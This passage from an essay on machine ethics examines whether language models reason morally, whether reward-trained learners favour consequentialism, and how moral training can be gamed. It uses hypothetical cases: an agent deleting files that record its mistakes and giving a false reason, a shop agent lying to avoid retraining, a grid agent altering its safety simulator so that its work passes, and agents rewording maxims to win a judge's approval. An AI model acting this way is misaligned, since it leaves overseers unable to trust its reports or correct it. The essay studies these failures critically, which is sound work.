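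The proposed remedy is to test how verdicts respond to new cases. Joshua May, one of the paper's authors, thinks a competent model should be sensitive to morally relevant reasons (UAB Reporter, 2026). For example, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but usually acceptable when planning a surprise party. Whether the lie happens on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference. Researchers would write unfamiliar cases, vary both kinds of detail and check whether only the relevant ones change the verdict. They would also write questions designed so that a model can't guess what the questioner wants to hear.

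Such tests would catch a model that merely recognises famous examples. They could also show which facts affect its verdicts without relying on its explanations. If a model responded to the right facts in thousands of new cases, people could have considerable confidence in its verdicts even if it described its reasoning poorly. May does not think current systems have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might.

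Some definitions of competence include more than these experiments can measure. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a strong sense of competence that requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, and holds that current models lack it. That may be right, but following Kant's or Scanlon's procedure correctly does not obviously require concern for anyone, and these experiments can measure that narrower ability.

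### Justification after the fact

A common reply is that people do no better. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in 2001 that people usually reach moral verdicts by quick intuition and find reasons afterwards. If this does not disqualify people from moral reasoning, it should not automatically disqualify models. *Agentic Large Language Models* also warns against holding models to standards that people would not meet.

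Muhammad, in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, considers a related objection to a demanding standard, drawing on the philosopher Robert Brandom. On Brandom's view, giving a reason means taking on a commitment. Other people can draw out its consequences, and a speaker who learns that two of her commitments conflict has to give one up. Whether she answers for the reason later matters more than how she arrived at it.

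Muhammad tested this in one conversation with Claude Sonnet about whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. Claude opposed a ban, partly because such companions can comfort lonely people. Muhammad then asked it to suppose long-term studies had found that the companions increase social withdrawal and worsen mental health. Claude acknowledged the conflict and wrote that a ban would become easier to defend, but never withdrew its claim about comfort. Muhammad concludes that Claude described how to revise a view but did not fully revise its own.

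This is a harsh reading of a single conversation. The studies were hypothetical, so a conditional answer was reasonable, and a model that abandoned its claims whenever a user mentioned unnamed studies would be too easy to persuade. Muhammad also concedes that people forget what they have said and overlook contradictions in ordinary conversation. Still, the standard suggests a useful test for both people and models. A tester can present a new case in which a reason they have already endorsed leads to an unwelcome conclusion, then see whether they accept the conclusion, revise the reason or ignore the conflict.

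People also justify moral verdicts after reaching them, so a model that does this may still be reasoning morally. But the comparison doesn't make the model's explanations more accurate. A doctor who invents a reason for her diagnosis after making it may still be a good doctor, but her patients would be unwise to use that reason to predict her next diagnosis.

How much this matters also depends on the moral test. Scanlon's test is whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle, which does not depend on how somebody arrived at it. If a model guessed that the station should free Jones and only then found the argument from individual complaints, the argument would be just as good, and a reader could check it.

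Kant's test applies to the maxim on which a person actually acts. A model's hidden motives therefore affect whether the maxim passes when the model itself acts, but not when it judges someone else's plan, because that person can supply the maxim. Suppose a software agent deletes a colleague's files and says it did so to free up space, when it actually deleted them because they recorded its mistakes. The maxim of deleting unneeded files to free up space might easily pass the test, but the agent did not act on that maxim.

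## Whether optimizing learners suit only consequentialist ethics

If Kant's test applies to the maxim an agent really acts on, one might suspect that an agent trained to maximize reward has the same purpose in every maxim, which is to get more reward. It would then judge each act by its consequences, however often it wrote about duty. This suspicion comes from the structure of reinforcement learning, and its best-known statement is cautious.

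### Gabriel's and Roff's arguments

Gabriel begins by noting that reinforcement learning and act utilitarianism have the same structure. Both aim to maximize a total over time under uncertainty, reward in one case and happiness in the other. Gabriel therefore thinks it will probably be "easier" to align reinforcement learners with utilitarianism or another consequentialist theory than with the alternatives.

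Gabriel calls it "less obvious" how reinforcement learning could serve those alternatives, and the difficulty varies among them. Some views require only that people have enough of a good, such as respect. Researchers had already proposed agents for this purpose, called quantilizers, that are indifferent between the outcomes in a top tier. Rights are harder to build in, because a right protects a person even when violating it would benefit others more in total. Gabriel writes that it may be difficult to specify and guarantee respect for rights in an agent guided mainly by optimization. He mentions constrained optimization, in which the agent maximizes its reward within set limits, but programmers would have to specify the limits completely in advance, and the agent tends to respect them only approximately. Kantian and contractualist theories also require the agent to understand what a reason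 is and put reasons through a hypothetical test, which was well beyond most artificial agents in 2020.

Gabriel was arguing against the assumption that engineers can solve the technical problem first and load in whatever values they like afterwards. His argument holds if a training method makes some values harder to instil than others. It does not depend on the stronger claim that optimizing learners suit *only* consequentialist ethics.

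*Expected Utilitarianism* (Roff, 2020) goes further and argues that reinforcement learning brings in a crude hedonistic act utilitarianism. The agent uses reward to judge which act will lead to the most value later, as a utilitarian uses pleasure and pain. Roff also compares AI safety problems to old objections to utilitarianism. Reward hacking, in which an agent discovers an unintended way to score highly, resembles the case of the utilitarian who must agree with Jeremy Bentham that a children's game is as good as poetry if it gives as much pleasure. An agent that tampers with its own inputs to receive more reward resembles someone who chooses to be connected to a machine that gives endless pleasure.

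The comparison between learners and utilitarians is weakest on whose good counts. A utilitarian adds up everyone's happiness, while a learner's reward is a number that can stand for anything, including winning at chess. Roff's example of act utilitarianism going wrong is a person who jumps a queue because her time matters more to her. That person is an egoist, since a utilitarian would have counted the people behind her. Roff acknowledges that utilitarianism is not egoism, and that a learner lacks the social feelings and the grasp of an overall goal that utilitarians expect of people. She also insists that choosing a reward is a moral choice. This seems right, but it weakens the comparison, because a designer can choose to reward keeping promises.

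### A penalty for lying

What a learner maximizes is its expected return,

E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …],

where r₁ is the reward at the first step, r₂ the reward at the second, and so on. E means the average over everything that might happen. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

Suppose a furniture shop uses a software agent to answer customers, and its only reward is a penalty of 1 for each lie, with γ = 0.9. A customer asks whether her sofa has left the warehouse. It has not. If the agent tells her the truth, the manager will load a new script tomorrow that makes the agent lie to two other customers. If it lies to her, the manager will leave it alone and it will tell everyone the truth tomorrow. The two returns are:

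- Lie today: −1
- Tell the truth today: 0 + 0.9 × (−2) = −1.8

The agent that maximizes its return therefore lies. Making the penalty a thousand times larger does not change this, because −1,000 is still better than −1,800. By contrast, a constraint on each act forbids today's lie because it is a lie, even if telling it would prevent two lies tomorrow. Gabriel calls such a limit a side-constraint, a term he takes from the philosopher Robert Nozick.

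An agent that maximizes reward will accept a penalty for lying whenever it gains more from the lie. If a shop's agent gets a reward of 5 for every sale and a penalty of 1 for every lie, it gains 4 by lying to make a sale it would otherwise lose. A penalty above 5 will stop it, but it will lie again when a bigger sale brings a reward larger than the penalty.

Knoks and Slavkovik argue in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* that a step that earns a negative reward can still belong to the best overall policy, and that the policy is the natural standard for judging whether a step is right. They add that a single reward number can represent only one kind of moral reason. Suppose you break a promise to have dinner with a friend because you have to save a drowning child. You did the right thing, but your promise still gives you a reason to apologize. If the programmer has merged the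 promise and the child's life into one total, that separate reason is lost.

Some researchers therefore give the agent several rewards and rank them. The agent first maximizes the reward for the most important value, then uses the next reward to choose among the policies that remain. With honesty at the top, no sale could justify a lie. However, the shop's agent would still lie today, because one lie scores better on honesty than two. Knoks and Slavkovik object instead that a fixed ranking is too rigid. The child's life outweighs a dinner, but in other situations a promise may matter more than someone's welfare.

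### Rewriting moral theories as maximization

Setting γ = 0 would make the shop's agent honest, because only today's penalty would count, and that is 1 for lying and 0 for telling the truth. The same approach works for any theory that sorts the available acts into permitted and forbidden ones. If each permitted act scores 1 and each forbidden act scores 0, an agent that maximizes the score of its present act will do only what the theory permits.

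In a related technique called consequentializing, philosophers describe outcomes in enough detail to include who does what and when, then rank them so that the best available outcome always results from an act the original theory permits. For the shop's agent, the outcome "I lie now" would rank below "I lie twice tomorrow". The ranking would change tomorrow, when lying that day would rank lowest.

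Defenders of rewriting deontological theories as rankings of outcomes think it shows that people can accept deontological verdicts and still hold that one should bring about the best outcome. Critics reply that the ranking explains nothing, because somebody worked out the verdicts first and arranged the outcomes to fit. They also object that the rewritten theory gives each agent her own ranking, which changes from moment to moment, while a central feature of classic consequentialism is that it ranks outcomes the same way for everybody. Some theories may be impossible to rewrite this way. Maximization cannot reproduce a theory that allows for situations in which every available act is wrong, because among a finite number of acts at least one always has the highest score.

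The technique refutes the claim that a maximizing machine can follow only consequentialist ethics, since such a machine can choose the same acts as a deontologist. But it does little to answer Gabriel, who was writing about what is easy to build and guarantee. To write a reward that gives 1 to every permissible act, a programmer needs something that can already apply Kant's test to every maxim the agent might adopt.

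A more informative attempt puts universalization into the formula itself. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, use a utility function that economists had developed for people. Leaving out its terms for envy and guilt, it is

utility = (1 − κ) × A + κ × B,

where A is the player's average payoff given what she expects the other player to do, and B is her average payoff if the other player used the same strategy as she does. The weight κ (kappa) measures what the researchers call Kantian morality.

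In one of their games, two players move in turn, and each is equally likely to go first. If both cooperate, each gets 45 points. If the first cooperates and the second defects, the first gets 10 and the second gets 90. If both defect, each gets 15. Consider a player with κ = 1, who looks only at what would happen if both players used her strategy. If she always returns cooperation, she gets 45. If she cooperates when moving first but defects against a cooperative partner when moving second, she gets 10 half the time and 90 the other half, for an average of 50. The fully "Kantian" player therefore betrays the person who trusted her, as Kant's borrower does. She would return cooperation if mutual cooperation gave each player 55 points instead.

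The formula captures a form of universalization, in which the player asks how well she would do if everyone acted the same way. It includes no maxim and no test for contradiction, so a change of ten points can reverse its verdict. Writing something called Kantian morality as a utility function does not show that the function gives the same verdicts as Kant.

### The training objective, what a model learns and how it answers

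A student who reads Kant only to get good marks may still learn to apply Kant's test correctly, and may apply it years later with no marks at stake. The same distinctions apply to a trained model. The training objective determines how training adjusts the model, the content learned is the information and dispositions that result, and the procedure is what the model does while answering a particular question. Inferring that a model reasons as a consequentialist because it was trained by maximizing reward treats the training objective as evidence about the content learned and the procedure.

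Language models also learn to predict human writing before they are trained on any reward. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, distinguish objectives that score outcomes, which they call consequentialist, from objectives that score actions directly, which they call deontological. Their example of a deontological objective is training a system to imitate human actions, which is much like predicting human text. These labels describe what the objective scores, not the model's ethics, since a model can learn to imitate a utilitarian. Scoring actions does not guarantee side-constraints either. The shop's penalty applied to the act of lying, but the agent still lied because it added up penalties over time.

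If training by reward made models utilitarian, a questionnaire about utilitarian beliefs should show it. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) gave fifteen models an enlarged version of such a questionnaire, which psychologists use with people. The models' answers had consistent patterns but differed considerably from the answers of ordinary people and from the positions of established moral theories. The models had evidently learned moral content that no one could have predicted from the form of their training.

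Marklund and colleagues point out that developers usually train a model for a limited time and then freeze it. A frozen model asked about Jones in the transmitter room receives no reward and is not explicitly maximizing one. It might still behave as if it were, so researchers have to examine its choices.

Lu and colleagues did this with GPT-4o in three types of economic game, with six sets of payoffs for each. In the game described above, GPT-4o cooperated 97 percent of the time when moving first and 98 percent of the time after the other player had cooperated. People in an earlier experiment cooperated 30 and 31 percent of the time. People cooperated more when it paid better, while GPT-4o hardly responded to the payoffs. The utility function fitted to GPT-4o's choices had a Kantian weight of 0.05, compared with 0.10 for people, and a weight of 0.61 on guilt about getting more than the other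 player, compared with 0.24 for people.

Lu and colleagues advise against reading these figures as GPT-4o's utility function. The fitting procedure allows for random error, so it can produce weights for almost any set of choices, whether or not the chooser maximizes anything. A maximizer should respond when the payoffs change, but GPT-4o mostly did not. The researchers suspect it followed a fixed rule such as "cooperate when possible", which is closer to simple rule-following than to utilitarianism or universalization.

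By contrast, two models trained to reason before answering, o3-mini and o4-mini, almost never cooperated, except that they accepted offers in a bargaining game. Their choices fitted a player who maximizes her own points. This supports the worry that some optimized models behave like maximizers, but these models seemed to maximize their own points rather than the general good. Mutual defection gives the lowest possible total in all six versions of the game, so two utilitarians would avoid it. The instructions described the decisions as a way to earn points, which may have encouraged the models to pursue them. Like the free-riding in public goods games, these results make reasoning models look more like egoists than utilitarians.

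Lu and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o on the choices and reasoning that follow from two utility functions, one purely self-interested and the other including the Kantian term. The resulting agents set prices for two competing firms. If only the firms' profits count, the Kantian term should favour high prices, because the firms earn most when both charge the monopoly price. Yet the "moral" agent set lower prices than the self-interested one, and under a prompt that stressed competition its prices were well below the normal competitive level. The researchers see this as a sign that moral preferences make pricing more stable and competitive. It may also mean that the agent had learned to act as people expect a moral person to act, including towards customers, instead of learning the function that generated its training examples.

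### What language models change in Gabriel's argument

Gabriel noted that reasoning and offering reasons seem to require an advanced grasp of natural language and an ability to take other people's perspectives. Language models cast doubt on his premise that machines lack these capabilities. They can write down a maxim, list the people a principle affects and describe each person's complaint. In experiments on resource-rational contractualism, they also simulated negotiation well when prompted to. Language models can now attempt the tests, although they do these things unevenly and the reasons they write may not be the ones that produce their verdicts.

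His premise about guarantees still stands, because fluency in moral language does not ensure that a model will respect a right in every case. GPT-4 approved of killing the healthy patient for her organs even though its prompt included an instruction against treating people as mere means, so a model may understand a prohibition and still not follow it.

The similar scores for Kantian and utilitarian reasoning on MoReBench-Theory count a little against the claim that consequentialism is easier to instil, but those models were following a description of each theory. Experiments that train models towards different theories test the claim better, because it is about training.

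### Training models with moral rewards

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, fine-tuned a model with two billion parameters on repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In this game each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. One version used a utilitarian reward, the sum of both players' payoffs. Another used a deontological reward, which penalized the agent for defecting against a player who had just cooperated. The training produced cooperative agents and could make an agent unlearn a selfish strategy from earlier training. Some strategies also carried over to other simple games.

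An optimizing learner can therefore acquire a disposition to follow a norm without being rewarded for the overall outcome. But the norm is implemented as a penalty for each breach, not as a limit on what the agent may do, so the shop's problem remains. The penalty also has a loophole. Suppose the other player copies whatever the agent did in the previous round. An agent that starts defecting is penalized twice, because the other player still cooperates in the round of the first defection. After that, the other player defects too, and the agent can defect for the rest of the game without further penalties because it is no longer defecting against a cooperator. The agent gains nothing from this if only avoiding penalties counts, but the example shows that a reward for not breaking a norm can differ from a reward for caring about the person the norm protects.

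The games are also too simple to test either moral theory. Each game gives the model two moves and states the payoff for each, so the model does not have to describe a maxim or work out who has a complaint. A utilitarian and a Kantian could cooperate in every round for different reasons.

*MoralReason* (2025) trained models on moral dilemmas, rewarding their reasoning as well as their decisions. The researchers then tested them on unfamiliar cases with a prompt that mentioned no moral theory, so any preference had to come from the model itself. Training for utilitarianism raised the score for alignment with that theory from 0.207 to 0.964, while training for deontology raised the corresponding score from 0.207 to 0.657. Training for virtue ethics worked less well.

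We would expect this difference if Gabriel is right, but his explanation is not the only one. Both models learned by maximizing a reward for matching a theory. The utilitarian answer may be easier to recognise, because a rule about total welfare settles most cases in the same way, while deontologists disagree about which duty takes priority. The deontological score was also only about two thirds, and an agent that respects rights at that rate does not respect them in the sense that Gabriel wanted to guarantee.

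Rewarding moral reasoning risks teaching a model only the wording. Arth Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, attributes this result in a two-billion-parameter model to a judge that gave nearly every piece of reasoning the same score, so moral language earned the reward whatever the agent did.

### Reason-based reinforcement learning

Another approach uses reward to train the agent for its ordinary task and handles its moral reasons separately. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) presents such an agent, built for a small simulated world in which it must deliver a package across a narrow bridge. There may be people on the bridge, whom the agent could knock into the river, and people already in the water, who will drown unless it rescues them.

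The agent has a reasoning unit with rules that lead from facts to duties. If someone is in the water, the agent has a duty to rescue them, and if someone is on the bridge, it has a duty not to push them off. Each rule holds by default unless a more important one overrides it, as in some formal systems for moral argument. The agent starts without the rules it needs. When it ignores a drowning person, a moral judge tells it that it had a reason to rescue them, and it adds the rule. The judge can also teach it which duty comes first when it cannot fulfil both.

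Separate parts of the system then make the agent act on its duties. Dargasz proposes using a shield, a component that removes forbidden moves from the agent's options, to enforce the duty not to push people. For the rescue, reinforcement learning trains a network to reach the person in the water. Because a shield constrains each act, the shop's agent could not lie today if it had one that reliably detected lies, whatever the manager planned for tomorrow. In the early tests, the agent learned its duties from feedback and conformed to them.

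So an architecture can include reinforcement learning and still give duties a role that no amount of reward can override. It is less clear how far this result extends to Kant and Scanlon. Dargasz represented the morally relevant facts as propositions for the agent to recognize, but much of the difficulty in writing a maxim is picking those facts out of a cluttered situation. The judge was also a program with fixed rules.

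The agent will learn whichever priorities the judge teaches. Dargasz suggests that an agent that pushes one person off the bridge to rescue another from drowning could be reasoning soundly, if it has learned that rescue takes priority. Many Kantians would object, and a contractualist would want to compare the complaints of the person pushed and the person drowning. The system can include such reasons, but it has no test for deciding between them.

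### Fixed limits in a developer's document

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, makes similar distinctions in ordinary language and draws on both of the moral ideas at issue here. In it, Anthropic recommends ideals of universalization, such as the golden rule and asking which policies one would want a broader class of agents to follow in the same situation. Anthropic also asks Claude to act, where feasible, in ways that a very wide range of people could reasonably accept. The first recommendation is closer to universalization than to Kant's search for a contradiction, and the second resembles Scanlon's test but does not require comparing individual objections to a principle.

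The constitution also contains a short list of absolute limits, such as never helping to create biological weapons capable of mass casualties. Claude is not supposed to weigh these limits against other considerations. They restrict its own actions and do not set a goal for it to promote, so the limit on biological weapons does not direct it to do whatever would prevent other people from making them. The document also covers a case like the shop's, and says that Claude should keep to a limit now even if that means someone will later retrain it to violate one.

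A designer who wanted only to minimize violations would have written the opposite. Anthropic justifies the limits partly by their predictability, which is a consequence, so a rule consequentialist could support them too. The document describes the behaviour Anthropic intends, which the company still has to produce through training.

### How optimization could corrupt a principle

Marklund and colleagues give the most formal argument that this last step may fail. They consider an agent that knows its environment well and picks the policy π with the highest expected reward,

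Σ ρ(o | π) × r(o),

where ρ(o | π) is the probability that the policy leads to outcome o, and r(o) is the reward for that outcome. The designer cannot write down everything people care about, so r is only an approximation of what they really want.

One of their examples is an agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on having few outages and on passing simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because protective equipment shuts down when a sensor reading crosses a threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds to reduce outages and alters the simulator so that the software still passes. Only a competent agent could make these changes, which earn it an excellent score but put the grid in danger of a catastrophic blackout.

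Their main theorem gives a lower limit on how much information about people's real preferences the reward must contain if a highly capable agent is to stay safe:

information needed ≥ D ÷ p.

Here p is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent has of bringing about any particular outcome. D is a KL divergence that grows as the results of pursuing an arbitrary goal fall further below the safety threshold. If each outcome is hard to bring about, p is tiny and the requirement is enormous, because the reward has to identify many safe outcomes in case some are unattainable. For a coding agent, Marklund and colleagues imagine terabytes of information for each of millions or billions of outcomes.

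These are illustrative guesses, and the theorem has demanding conditions. The designer must fix the reward in advance, and the agent must find the policy that maximizes it. The basic version also assumes that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other. A second version lets the agent generalize perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between them. Language models generalize far more richly from human writing, so the theorem does not show that they need anywhere near this much information. Marklund and colleagues also prove that limited optimization can do better than none. Developers can limit optimization by keeping a model close to its earlier version or by stopping training early.

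Still, the mechanism does not depend on the exact size of the requirement, and it could affect Kantian and contractualist training too. Suppose the furniture shop rewards its agent for sales and also for stating maxims that a model judge approves. The shop wants the agent to give up a sale when its maxim fails. But the agent would get more reward by making the sale and describing its maxim differently, perhaps by adding circumstances so rare that universal adoption would do no harm, as in the maxim of lying when one is called John Doe. This could happen without the agent planning any deception, because training makes any description that the judge approves more common. With a contractualist reward, the agent could learn to leave out the customer whose objection would have prevented the sale.

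Researchers could test for this by recording an agent's acts and stated maxims before and after training, then having people who do not know which records came from after training assess whether each maxim fits the act. If the agent kept misleading customers at the same rate while the judge approved more of its maxims, training would have improved only the descriptions.
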